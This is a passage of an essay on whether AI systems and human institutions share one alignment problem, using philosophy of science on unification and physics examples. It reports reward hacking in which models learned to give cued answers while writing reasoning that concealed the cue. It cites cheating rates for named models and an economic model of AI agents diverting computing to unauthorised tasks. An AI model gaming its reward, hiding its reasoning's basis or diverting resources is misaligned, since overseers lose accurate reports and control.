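# How to tell a real common theory of alignment from a shared vocabulary for companies, states and AI systems

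## What is claimed when companies, states and neural networks are all called agents?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend and to respect what people value. Shareholders and voters face a similar problem, though most discussion of alignment is about software. Managers pursue projects their shareholders never wanted, and governments gradually stop doing what their voters want. Some writers conclude that these are all one problem, and that one theory should cover companies, states, markets and neural networks (the programs behind current AI, whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process adjusts rather than rules that a programmer wrote).

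A cross-domain framework is a theory that AI systems and human institutions share an alignment problem and can be described with the same concepts. The long record of companies and governments would be evidence about AI if such a framework were true, but not if it were only a manner of speaking.

### The vocabulary

To call a system aligned, we have to specify with whom. A social media company can serve its shareholders well but its users badly. A tax office can follow the finance minister's wishes while defying the legislature's. A language model asked to repair a program can please the person who asked by deleting the test that the program fails, but this harms whoever runs the program later. LaCroix (2026) treats this as the central issue in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, arguing that the useful question is whether a system is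 aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed.

In one sense, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can predict well by supposing that it pursues goals. If we suppose that a social media company wants revenue, that a state wants to keep its territory, and that a coding model "wants" its program to run, we can expect the company to resist a law limiting screen time, the state to send troops to a threatened border, and the model to try another route when the first one fails. Economists use the word differently, to mean a party hired to act for another party, called the principal. A manager is an agent in both senses. A thermostat might be an agent in the first sense, but it isn't one in the second because nobody hired it. People arguing about AI can switch between these meanings without anyone noticing.

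An optimizer is a system that pushes some measurable quantity up or down across a range of circumstances. A company's designers try many versions of a page and keep whichever holds users longest. An education ministry changes curricula and budgets until average marks rise. With a language model, the clearest optimizer is the training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the network so that its answers earn more reward. This doesn't settle whether the finished model is itself an optimizer, a question people tend to overlook when they compare the model with a company.

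These systems usually optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. In an example from *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" for the recommendation software, "daily active users" for the company and "quarterly revenue" for the market. The paper's public policy example is the school system, where political pressure focuses attention on standardised test scores and the aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens goes unstated. For a language model, the proxy might be a human rater's approval or an automatic check on the final answer.

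AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a system scores well on its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes a clear example. Researchers put cues into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and rewarded the cued answer even where it was wrong. The models learned to give the cued answer and to write reasoning that made it look correct, without mentioning the cue. Siegel and Turpin compare this to a student who writes what an opinionated professor wants to hear. A company does something similar when it raises its count of daily users by getting people to scroll compulsively, and so does a state school that drills its pupils on the format of the exam.

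These three cases resemble each other, but current measurements give some reason for caution about how much the resemblance explains. The security company Gray Swan tested recent models in 25 scenarios to see how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a reward hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. "Optimizers game their proxies" is true of all four, but it does not explain why one model does it about eighty times as often as another, which is what a developer would most want to know.

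### Corporations as slow AIs

The popular version of the idea starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, so it takes over the world's resources and eventually decides that humans are in the way. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk given in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross said that such machines had existed for centuries in the form of corporations, which he called "very old, very slow" AIs. He said each corporation has an overt goal, such as selling beer or electric cars, and an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that fails to do so goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Corporations usually bring in revenue by pursuing their overt goal, but sometimes they manipulate their surroundings so that the money comes in regardless.

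The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, draws advice for AI from the comparison. Humans run companies but often fail to restrain them. O'Reilly attributes this to shareholders paying executives and directors in stock options, which gives the overseers the same reward function as the company they oversee. His example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings on the opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. For AI, he recommends training on several goals at once, along with registration and regular audits like those public companies already undergo.

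Much of this describes companies well but is a less reliable guide to AI. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, compares the two trait by trait. Corporations far outdo individuals on work that can be divided among many people; no single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. When work can't be divided, they are barely better than their best employee. A company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 would have done little more than pick its strongest player. Corporations also cannot think faster than their staff or run perfect copies of themselves. And they consist of people, most of whom would balk at a plan that destroyed everyone, including themselves.

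The analogy also supports opposite conclusions. Stross and O'Reilly use corporations as a warning. Katja Grace, a researcher who has written on the case for AI risk, uses them as a reason to doubt that case, since corporations are powerful, goal-directed and imperfectly aligned, and humanity is still around. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues in reply that corporations are the wrong comparison, because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any firm. They could all have their facts right and still disagree, because they choose different members of the class and different traits to carry across. The analogy does not settle which choice is right.

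### The research version

Academic writers have stated the idea more carefully. LaCroix treats AI alignment as a special case of the coordination problems that arise among any agents with different goals and different information. On his definition, an alignment problem can arise whenever a human delegates a task to an AI and either the AI's objective differs from the human's true objective or one side knows things the other does not. Almost all delegation, to a machine or a person, involves some gap in information, so the definition is more useful for classifying failures than for predicting them. LaCroix also distinguishes human agents, who bring their own values to a job, from AI systems, which have only the objective function that somebody programmed.

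Others widen the list of things that need aligning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers economies and states that might keep running while they cease to depend on human labour or thought, and asks how to keep whole societal systems, not just one powerful AI, in line with human interests. Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time, arguing that an AI that serves its operator perfectly can still do harm if the operator's goals are bad for everyone else. Ordinary AI safety work also gives reasons to widen the list. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. It calls for alignment research to extend beyond single conversations to systems with vast numbers of agents, which are already something like organisations.

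Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people work in this research area. The figure is rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. These researchers hope to turn alignment into a mature science by modelling cultures, markets, AI-assisted institutions and even the separate drives within one AI. Their listed outputs include Richard Ngo's *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, which looks for one account of agents of every size, and *A Phylogeny of Agents*, from the group Equilibria.

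### A word, an analogy or a law

Claims in this literature come in three strengths, and a single essay can contain all of them.

The weakest claim is that the same word can be used for all three. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) introduces the "agential-alignment problem", the problem of making a firm's semi-autonomous agents, human and algorithmic, serve the organisation's objectives. The term is useful to a manager who now supervises both, but one can adopt it without making any new predictions about the staff or the software.

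A useful analogy does more, because it gives people something to investigate. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) takes from institutional economics the idea that good institutions redirect self-interest without reducing it. A property right, for example, leaves people as greedy as before but makes theft less profitable than trade. The paper proposes building AI systems the same way, with incentives arranged so that each component does best by doing what people want. The idea comes from economics, but only tests on AI components can show whether it works. O'Reilly's point about stock options similarly raises a good question about any AI that monitors another AI, which is whether training has rewarded both for the same thing. Answering it requires examining the monitor itself.

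The strongest claim is that the two domains share a law or mechanism, meaning that the same dependence holds in both and measuring it in one should change what people expect in the other. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) offers a candidate. In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task nobody authorised. Diversion raises the return on the computing that still does useful work, and through prices this pulls the agents back towards production. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, and such a loss reduces the return to production more than the agent's reward from diverting. Market discipline therefore weakens as diversion spreads, and the same economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion. This claim could turn out false, but it has not yet been tested. Pinter got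 his parameter values by asking frontier AI models for plausible ones, so his finding of a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion rests on the AI models' estimates rather than on observed behaviour.

### The quarrel over the ant colony

The standing complaint against cross-domain frameworks is that they are presented as general laws but supply only a shared word. An ant colony, for example, can be described in the vocabulary of several fields. Harvester ants leave the nest each morning, follow scent trails, and strengthen the trails that lead to food, while the others fade. An economist can call this a market in which the strength of the scent acts as a price. A biologist can call the colony a superorganism, with ants for cells. A cognitive scientist can call it an information processor that stores its memory in the trails and shifts its attention by moving workers around. People who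 collect such descriptions hope to find out how they are related. If the economist's and the engineer's concepts of an agent turned out to come from the same mathematics, methods for aligning one kind of agent might carry over to the other with little extra work.

A sceptic will answer that the plain account already includes the ants and the trails, and that the other descriptions add no facts. No ant pays another, and calling a crowd of workers "attention" does not change where one should expect the crowd to be in ten minutes. The ants do the same thing whoever is watching, so these descriptions are neither true nor false, though they may suggest good questions. At worst, such a description fits every possible behaviour and so rules nothing out.

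The defence is that the descriptions did not survive by accident. Economists kept the language of prices because the mathematics that comes with it predicts how scattered individuals will divide themselves among resources. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, works this defence out for a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist writes down how the density $\rho_i$ of the organism changes in each tube $i$ of its network:

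$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

The first term pulls each tube towards a target density $\rho_i^*$, which depends on the nutrients available, and the second evens out differences with the neighbouring tubes $N(i)$. Under a model like this, the organism should recover from familiar disturbances and learn nothing from one trial to the next. Developmental biologists expect it to respond flexibly to new disturbances. Computer scientists expect the time it takes to solve a maze to grow roughly as $n^2 \log n$, where $n$ is the number of junctions. Hallgren reports that different predictions hold in different contexts, and he declines to attempt a unified theory.

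This answers the charge that all such descriptions are empty, but it gives less support to the word "agent". In Hallgren's account, the control theorist grants the slime mould a minimal sort of agency and the cognitive scientist denies it any, yet both predict that it will not learn across trials. The prediction comes from the equation, whether or not the mould is called an agent. Some formulas are also less definite than the control theorist's. The one Hallgren gives for developmental biology, $G_{\text{system}} = f(g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n, C)$, means that the goals of the whole depend somehow on the goals of the parts and on how the parts coordinate. Until someone specifies $f$, it is hard to imagine an organism that would contradict it. And if each field's model works only within its own range, that is a reason to keep several models. Using one field's methods in another would require a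 tested link between their models.

### Why a funder should care

Relabeling is redescribing known facts in shared terms without making any new fact more or less likely. Unification is showing that facts from different domains depend on the same thing, so that you can use one to learn about the others. Philosophers have tried to make this second idea exact, with mixed success. Calling the Purdue case "reward hacking" is relabeling if nothing further follows from it. It would be part of a unification if, for example, we could use the conditions under which drug companies mislead their regulators to predict which training set-ups produce models that mislead their raters.

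Suppose a foundation can fund one project on reward hacking. One applicant wants to study forty years of school testing, and another wants to run experiments on language models. If reward hacking depends on the same thing in both domains, the school study might be better value, because the data already exist and cover more time than any laboratory can. If the domains share only a vocabulary, it will be a good study of schools but will teach the foundation nothing about language models. Edelman and colleagues see a related danger in their own field, where "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. But a funder who dismisses every comparison as wordplay would ignore the school data even if they did bear on AI. The foundation should therefore ask the first applicant which result about schools would change their forecast for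 a language model, and by how much.

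## What separates a unified explanation from a shared name?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what a theory must do to unify the facts it covers rather than just group them under one name. They mostly had physics and biology in mind, but anyone can apply their accounts to a cross-domain framework. A foundation should ask its applicant how much a result about schools would change the forecast for a language model, and one account gives a way to measure this.

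### Counting facts and counting arguments

Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Gases are the standard example. Physicists once had one law for how the pressure of a gas changes with its volume and another for how quickly gases diffuse, and they had to accept each on its own evidence. When they began to treat a gas as a collection of moving molecules, both laws followed approximately from the mechanics of the molecules, so there were fewer independent facts to accept.

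Friedman counts only statements that are independently acceptable. Otherwise, someone could join Boyle's law of gases and Kepler's laws of planetary motion into one long sentence and claim to have reduced several facts to one. Roughly, two statements are independent if a person could have good enough grounds for accepting one without having good enough grounds for accepting the other. Joining the laws doesn't change the count, because experiments on gases give no one a reason to accept Kepler's laws.

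"Optimizers game their proxies" unifies what we know about Purdue Pharma, schools and language models only if evidence about one is also evidence about the others. The phrase resembles the molecular explanation because it replaces several sentences with one. But if forty years of test results convinced us that schools game their proxies and still gave us no grounds for a view about language models, we would have three separate facts described by the same phrase.

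Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, counts argument patterns instead of the facts that Friedman counts. An argument pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. A biologist's template might start with a population whose members vary in some inherited trait, add that one variant leaves more offspring, and conclude that this variant spreads. The blanks can be filled in for beaks or for the colour of moths. On this view, the best system of explanations draws the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

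Every truth can be derived from the single pattern "α, therefore α", or from "God wants α, and whatever God wants happens, therefore α". Kitcher called this spurious unification. To rule it out, he also required patterns to be stringent, meaning that their structure and filling instructions must restrict what can go into the blanks. If loosening the instructions would let a pattern yield any sentence at all, he counted its unification as spurious.

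A lot of talk about agents follows this pattern: the system pursues a goal, a certain action served the goal, so the system took the action. If a writer may choose the goal after seeing the action, the pattern is nearly as permissive as the one about God. The writer can say that a company that raised its prices wanted profit, one that cut them wanted market share, and one that gave its product away wanted goodwill. The pattern is much stricter if the writer has to identify the goal beforehand, for example from a manager's bonus contract or the reward function used in training. The restriction then comes almost entirely from the contract or reward function rather than from the word "agent".

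*Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that Kitcher's account, even with its stringency requirement, cannot capture the direction of explanation. Given the angle of the sun, we can work out the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains anything. The direction matters to people who want to change a system as well as forecast it. For example, heavy drilling for an exam may be a very good sign that a school's marks overstate what its pupils know, but banning the drills may not make the marks more accurate if the head teacher's job depends on them.

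### One formalism or one cause

Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, distinguished two kinds of unification, and the distinction fits the alignment case closely. Derivational unification means deriving different phenomena from the same mathematics, as economists do when they derive the behaviour of shoppers, voters and burglars from maximisation under constraints. Ontological unification means discovering that the same things in the world, such as the same causes, produce the different phenomena. A theory can achieve the first without the second. For example, a pendulum and a simple electrical circuit obey the same equation, so an engineer who has checked this can apply a solution for one to the other. But the two are different mechanisms, so a physical fix for the pendulum, such as oiling it, won't work on the circuit.

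A theory can still be very good without a known mechanism. Margaret Morrison's *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) argues that unifying and explaining are separate achievements, and James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory is one of its main cases. Maxwell's theory brought electricity, magnetism and light under one set of equations but left open how the waves were physically transmitted. So a critic can't dismiss a cross-domain framework just because nobody knows why it works. If a formula fitted to ministries did forecast the behaviour of language models, AI developers should use it, though without knowing the mechanism they would be less able to tell when it was about to stop working.

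For comparisons at an earlier stage, Mary Hesse's work on analogy from the 1960s is probably the most practical guide. Hesse sorted a model's properties into three groups. When physicists compare gas molecules to billiard balls, motion and collision belong to the positive analogy, since both have them, and colour belongs to the negative analogy, since molecules don't have it. The neutral analogy contains the properties not yet assigned to either group, and these make the model useful for research because researchers can check whether molecules have them too.

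We can sort the comparison between corporations and AI the same way. People build both to raise some measurable quantity, which belongs in the positive group. Corporations cannot run perfect copies of themselves, as Arbital's comparison notes, and this belongs in the negative group. The question that O'Reilly's stock options raise about AI monitors belongs in the neutral group. Hesse added that the properties must be causally connected in the familiar case. If Purdue's directors would have been just as lax on a fixed salary, the resemblance gives us no reason to worry about the monitor's training. An analogy with nothing left in the neutral group gives us nothing further to investigate, however apt it is.

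### Measuring the connection

These tests have yes-or-no answers, and people who like a framework will usually find a way to answer yes. Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* keeps Friedman's idea but replaces independent acceptability with probabilistic independence, which comes in degrees. Its Bayesian approach treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives.

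Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two findings and $b$ our background knowledge. The information that the first gives about the second is

$$I(p_1,p_2\mid b)=\log_2\frac{\Pr(p_2\mid p_1,b)}{\Pr(p_2\mid b)}$$

The fraction is the probability of the second finding after we learn the first, divided by its probability before. If the first is irrelevant, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If learning the first doubles the probability of the second, the result is one bit, and halving it gives minus one bit. The measure is symmetric, so $p_2$ gives as much information about $p_1$ as $p_1$ gives about $p_2$, which is why the measure doesn't help with the flagpole. Myrvold proves that no other formula meets a short list of requirements, including that irrelevant findings score zero and that the amounts from independent pieces of information are added together.

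Now take a hypothesis $h$. The degree to which it unifies the two findings is

$$U(p_1,p_2;h\mid b)=I(p_1,p_2\mid h,b)-I(p_1,p_2\mid b)$$

We take how informative each finding would be about the other if $h$ were true, and subtract how informative it is already. This keeps us from crediting a theory with a connection that is already part of our background knowledge.

Unification in this sense is evidence for $h$, and the proof is short. Measure the support for $h$ by the logarithm of its probability after the evidence divided by its probability before. Then

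$$\log_2\frac{\Pr(h\mid p_1,p_2,b)}{\Pr(h\mid b)}=\log_2\frac{\Pr(h\mid p_1,b)}{\Pr(h\mid b)}+\log_2\frac{\Pr(h\mid p_2,b)}{\Pr(h\mid b)}+U(p_1,p_2;h\mid b)$$

By Bayes' theorem, the left side equals the logarithm of $\Pr(p_1,p_2\mid h,b)/\Pr(p_1,p_2\mid b)$. By the definition of $I$, the numerator is $\Pr(p_1\mid h,b)\,\Pr(p_2\mid h,b)\,2^{I(p_1,p_2\mid h,b)}$, and the denominator is the same expression without $h$. Dividing gives one ratio for each finding and a factor of $2^U$. By Bayes' theorem again, the logarithm of each ratio is that finding's separate support for $h$. The joint support is therefore the sum of the two separate supports and the unification term $U$, without any assumption that nature is simple or any added bonus for elegance.

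### Schools and reward models in numbers

A reward model is a network trained to predict human ratings and then used to grade a language model's answers during training. Language models can learn to raise their reward more than they improve their answers in people's judgement, much as schools can raise marks faster than they raise learning. Two hypothetical studies test a remedy. In one, a ministry adds a second test that teachers cannot prepare pupils for, and the finding $p_1$ is that this at least halves the gap between marks and learning. In the other, a laboratory adds a second reward model, and the finding $p_2$ is that this at least halves the gap between reward and human judgement.

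Suppose that, given background knowledge, the findings are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that one mechanism causes both gaps, and suppose its prior probability is too small to noticeably affect these figures.

| Outcome | On background knowledge | If $h$ is true |
|---|---|---|
| Both remedies work | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Only the second test works | 0.25 | 0.05 |
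| Only the second reward model works | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Neither works | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Under $h$, each remedy still has an even chance of working, since $0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5$. But if the second test works in schools, the chance for the reward model rises to $0.45/0.5$, or 0.9. The information one success gives about the other is therefore $\log_2(0.9/0.5)=\log_2 1.8$, about 0.85 bits. On background knowledge alone it was zero, so $h$ unifies the findings by 0.85 bits.

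A framework scores zero if it leaves the probability of each finding at 0.5 and the joint probability at 0.25. Its supporters may be able to describe all four outcomes in its vocabulary, but no outcome of the school study would change their forecast for the reward model.

But a joint probability of 0.45 does not by itself show that a framework unifies the two cases. Another framework might hold that second measures are a good idea nearly everywhere, so that each remedy has about a 0.67 chance of working, independently of the other. The joint probability is again 0.45, and two successes support this framework by the same 0.85 bits, but that total is just the sum of the support from each success. Someone who accepts this framework gives the second reward model a 0.67 chance of working both before and after the school study.

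Such a person might expect a second measure to help in hospitals too, but the school study would have given them no new reason to think so. The claim that "optimizers game their proxies" may well work the same way. It can make reward hacking probable in every domain even if findings in one domain are not evidence about the others.

The 0.85 bits are also conditional on $h$. If $h$ has a probability of one in a thousand, a success in schools moves the foundation's real forecast for the reward model from 0.5 to only 0.5004. If $h$ has a probability of one half, the forecast moves to 0.7. Two successes multiply the probability of $h$ by only 1.8, so one striking parallel shouldn't persuade anyone. Ten independent pairs of successes would multiply the odds by about 357, raising a probability of one in a thousand to a little over one in four.

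A theory that merely lists its findings gets a unification score of zero. If $h$ is just the statement "$p_1$ and $p_2$", both findings are certain under it, so learning one cannot make the other more probable. But a good theory with all its numbers filled in may also make both findings certain, and so score zero. Myrvold therefore applies the measure to the theory before the numbers are filled in. Suppose a single force from the sun acts on all the planets and varies as some unknown power of distance. Measuring that power from one planet's orbit then constrains the orbits of the others. If each planet might have its own force, or if the force might be any function of distance, the connection disappears.

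For a theory of proxies, the unknown number might be the rate at which a proxy worsens as pressure on it increases. If the same rate has to hold for schools and reward models, data from schools are also evidence about reward models. That connection is lost if researchers fit a new rate in each domain, even though the equation stays the same. Hallgren's formula for developmental biology leaves $f$ unspecified, so it resembles the force that could be any function.

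### Coincidences and common causes

Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, distinguishes two things that people call unification. In mutual information unification, a hypothesis makes findings informative about each other, and $U$ measures how much. In common origin unification, a hypothesis traces the findings to one source. The two kinds often occur together, but neither requires the other.

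His example is a pair of identical records, each listing ten coin flips. The records could have come from one fair coin, flipped ten times and reported twice, or from two fair coins, each flipped ten times. A third hypothesis is that there were two coins and their results happened to match. The single-coin and matching-coins hypotheses both make the second record certain given the first, so each makes the pair 1,024 times as probable as the plain two-coin hypothesis does, but only the single-coin hypothesis gives the records a common origin.

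The philosopher Marc Lange objected that the evidence should support a common origin more than it supports a coincidence. Myrvold replies that the evidence raises the probability of both by the same factor, and that the coincidence ends up less credible because two ordinary coins matching ten times by luck was 1,024 times less probable to begin with than there being two ordinary coins. The reply seems right, but it leaves out a practical difference. If both records come from one coin, they will match again on the eleventh flip, whereas if the ten matches were luck, the chance of another is one half. Past parallels between firms and AI systems could likewise come from a common origin or from coincidence, and someone who wants a forecast needs to know which.

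Lange also raised the opposite case, in which a common origin gets no unification score. A patient has pleuritis (an inflamed lining of the lungs) and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both, and most people would prefer that single diagnosis to two unrelated diseases. But once we suppose that the patient has lupus, neither symptom changes the probability of the other, so lupus gets no higher a score on $U$ than two unrelated diseases do.

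Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, traces the preference for a single cause to the starting probabilities. If flu, lupus and the rare Bloom's syndrome each had a probability of one in a hundred, the probability of having both flu and Bloom's syndrome would be one in ten thousand, a hundred times lower than that of having lupus. Blanchard calls the corresponding term explanatory coherence, and it measures how much a hypothesis's explanations of the separate findings support one another. He accepts that this term, too, fails to distinguish a common cause from a brute coincidence. It also doesn't justify preferring single causes in general. Myrvold points out that if lupus were so rare that more patients had both other diseases, the doctor should favour the pair.

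This last point weakens the case for a common cause of proxy failure, which happens when a proxy becomes a worse guide to its goal once people use it to reward or select. The patient's two separate diseases are both conjectures, whereas we already know of separate local causes in schools and language models. Teachers' careers depend on marks, and training adjusts a network towards higher reward. Explaining both failures therefore doesn't require a coincidence, so the simplicity of a single deeper cause gives us little reason to believe in it. The evidence for such a cause would have to come from the findings.

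### Prediction, bookkeeping and surprise

Forster, in *Discussion*, grants that Myrvold has captured something important about unified theories but argues that predictive accuracy better explains why unification is valuable. Forster had earlier worked with Elliott Sober on overfitting, in which a flexible theory follows the accidental errors in its data and so predicts new data badly. A theory with separate adjustable numbers for firms, schools and models will fit the past of each very well by following such errors. Myrvold replies that the benefit Forster and Sober describe should shrink as data become more plentiful and exact, while the benefit of unification remains.

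They disagree about why unified theories deserve belief, but much less about how to test one. Both would check whether numbers estimated in one domain hold in another. For a cross-domain framework, that means making forecasts in a held-out domain, one whose data nobody used to build or tune the theory. Forster's emphasis is still a useful corrective, because the probabilities in the worked example are judgements. A framework's supporters can be generous when they set those probabilities, but they would find it harder to excuse a failed forecast.

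Patrick (2018), in *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue*, raises a more technical problem. If unification is a reason to believe a theory, logically equivalent theories should be equally unified, and a theory should unify equivalent bodies of evidence equally well. The leading Bayesian accounts don't meet this requirement. In the school example, $h$ gets 0.85 bits of unification if we record the results as two findings. If we record them as one finding, "both remedies worked", $h$ gets none, because there is no second finding to connect with the first. Patrick would base unity on relations in the world, such as causation, which stay the same however we write the evidence down.

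The objection is weaker than it first seems, because the total support for $h$ is 0.85 bits in both cases and only its label changes. But a unification score has no meaning until someone specifies what counts as a separate finding. Here the natural division is between evidence about institutions and evidence about AI systems. A researcher who instead splits one school study into twenty findings can report a lot of unification without having looked at any AI systems.

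The remaining challenge comes from Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, who think Myrvold takes too narrow a view of what counts as evidence. Sometimes it is surprising that anyone could find a unified theory at all, and they treat that discovery as evidence, even though it lies outside what the theory is about. Let $T$ be the claim that the right theory of some domain is a unified one, $E$ the claim that at least one unified theory fits the data we have, and $F$ the event that somebody finds one. They derive

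$$\Pr(T\mid F)=\frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(T)+\Pr(\text{not }T)\,\Pr(E\mid \text{not }T)}$$

How much the discovery of a fitting unified theory should raise the probability of $T$ depends on the last factor, the chance that such a theory would fit the data even if the truth were not unified. In the toy example, the probability of $T$ starts at 2/11, about 0.18. If a fitting theory was bound to exist anyway, finding it leaves that probability unchanged. If the chance was only one in ten, the probability rises to 0.69. Confidence in the particular theory found is slightly lower, at 0.66, because another unified theory might be the right one.

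Castellani and colleagues use conspiracy theories as an example of the first situation. These theories connect many events to one source, and believers find the fit astonishing. But the materials for building such a theory are so flexible that one could be made to fit almost any events, so the believers' astonishment is not evidence for the theory. Castellani and colleagues also give a scholarly example. Linguists could tie the spread of the Indo-European languages to the spread of either farming or horse riding, and later genetic evidence pointed to a more complicated history than either explanation.

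Anyone impressed that a single vocabulary covers firms, states, ants and neural networks should estimate the same factor, which here is the probability that a clever person could describe all of them as agents even if they had nothing important in common. If that probability is 0.95, the toy example's 0.18 rises only to 0.19. The rival descriptions of the ant colony suggest that the probability is high.

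## What did earlier general theories deliver?

Like alignment researchers today, earlier researchers hoped that one theory would cover very different things. The best earlier attempt came from physics, where a number measured in a fluid also held for a magnet. General systems theory, catastrophe theory, the Price equation and the economics of crime and marriage have more doubtful records. We can ask what each theory predicted in a held-out domain.

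### A number that fluids and magnets share

In a sealed vessel of very hot water, liquid and vapour sit together at different densities. As the vessel gets hotter, the two densities approach each other, and at 647 kelvin, water's critical temperature, the difference disappears. A magnet likewise loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature of its own. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, both follow the same kind of law:

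$$m \propto \epsilon^{\beta}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{T_c - T}{T_c}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in density or the magnetisation, and $\epsilon$ is the distance from the critical temperature $T_c$, as a fraction of $T_c$. Physicists call the power $\beta$ a critical exponent. Halving the distance to $T_c$ would shrink $m$ by 29% if $\beta$ were 0.5, but by only 20% if it were 0.326.

Carbon dioxide's critical temperature is 304 kelvin, less than half of water's. Experimenters have to measure that temperature separately for each substance, but they don't have to do so for the exponent $\beta$. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes a 1945 graph on which E. A. Guggenheim plotted eight fluids, each scaled by its own critical temperature and density, and all eight fell on one curve. This agreement across substances is called universality, and systems with the same exponents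 form a universality class. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002) collects measurements for the class that includes ordinary fluids and magnets with a single preferred axis.

| System | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Fluids, between liquid and vapour | 0.327 ± 0.002 and 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| Magnets with one preferred axis | 0.325 ± 0.002 and 0.331 ± 0.006 |
| Calculated for the whole class | 0.3264 |

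The calculated value follows from exponents that *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) derives from symmetry and mathematical consistency alone, without any measurements of fluids or magnets.

The agreement isn't perfect. One fluid experiment from 1995 gave 0.341 ± 0.002, and Pelissetto and Vicari acknowledge small discrepancies among results that otherwise agree. But the values were further apart in figures from 1971 that Batterman reprints, where $\beta$ was 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for the standard model of a magnet. Better experiments and calculations then brought them closer together, which we would not expect if the agreement were a coincidence.

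Mean-field theory was more general than the theory that replaced it. It ignores local fluctuations and gives $\beta = 1/2$ for both fluids and magnets, in any number of dimensions. In the later theory, $\beta$ depends on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of $m$. Two-dimensional systems of the same symmetry should have $\beta = 1/8$, and *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) reports that experiments agreed, including a 1984 measurement on a two-dimensional fluid.

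A material can also fail to fit any known class. Neutron measurements on one crystal form of iron fluoride gave 0.17 ± 0.02, and *Experimental and theoretical evidence for a new universality class in FeF3* proposes a new class for it. Fluids made of charged particles were harder to classify. Physicists expected some of them to have the mean-field value because electrical forces act over long distances. Later experiments and simulations put them in the same class as water, though sometimes only extremely close to the critical point. That qualification could be used to excuse any failed prediction, but experimenters can at least check it by measuring closer to that point.

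### Why the microscopic differences fade

The standard model of a magnet, the Ising model, is a lattice of tiny arrows that point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. It also works as a crude model of a fluid if "up" means a crowded spot and "down" an empty one. The physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the lattice into blocks, replacing each block with one arrow that points the way most of its members do, and shrinking the result back to the original spacing. The new lattice follows rules much like the old ones, but the arrows attract each other with different strengths. Physicists call repeating such steps the renormalization group.

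Suppose each block is $l$ sites wide. Matching patches of arrows now span fewer sites, so the lattice looks further from its critical point than before. Using the exponents of Chang and colleagues, one step multiplies $\epsilon$ by $l^{1.587}$ and the magnetisation by $l^{0.518}$. Therefore

$$m(\epsilon) = l^{-0.518}\, m(l^{1.587}\epsilon)$$

We can choose $l$ so that $l^{1.587}\epsilon = 1$. The $m$ on the right is then a fixed number and $l = \epsilon^{-1/1.587}$, which gives

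$$m \propto \epsilon^{0.518/1.587} = \epsilon^{0.326}$$

Two materials in the class also differ in many other ways, such as how strongly an atom affects its second-nearest neighbours, but blocking makes these differences smaller. By Pelissetto and Vicari's estimate, the difference that fades most slowly is multiplied by $l^{-0.84}$ at each step, where $l$ is the width of a block in sites. With blocks three sites wide, about 40% of it remains after one step and 1% after five. Liquid and vapour are not mirror images of each other, as "up" and "down" are, but this difference seems to fade even faster. All the materials in the class approach the same set of strengths, called a fixed point, and the exponents, including $\beta$, depend only on how the steps behave near that point.

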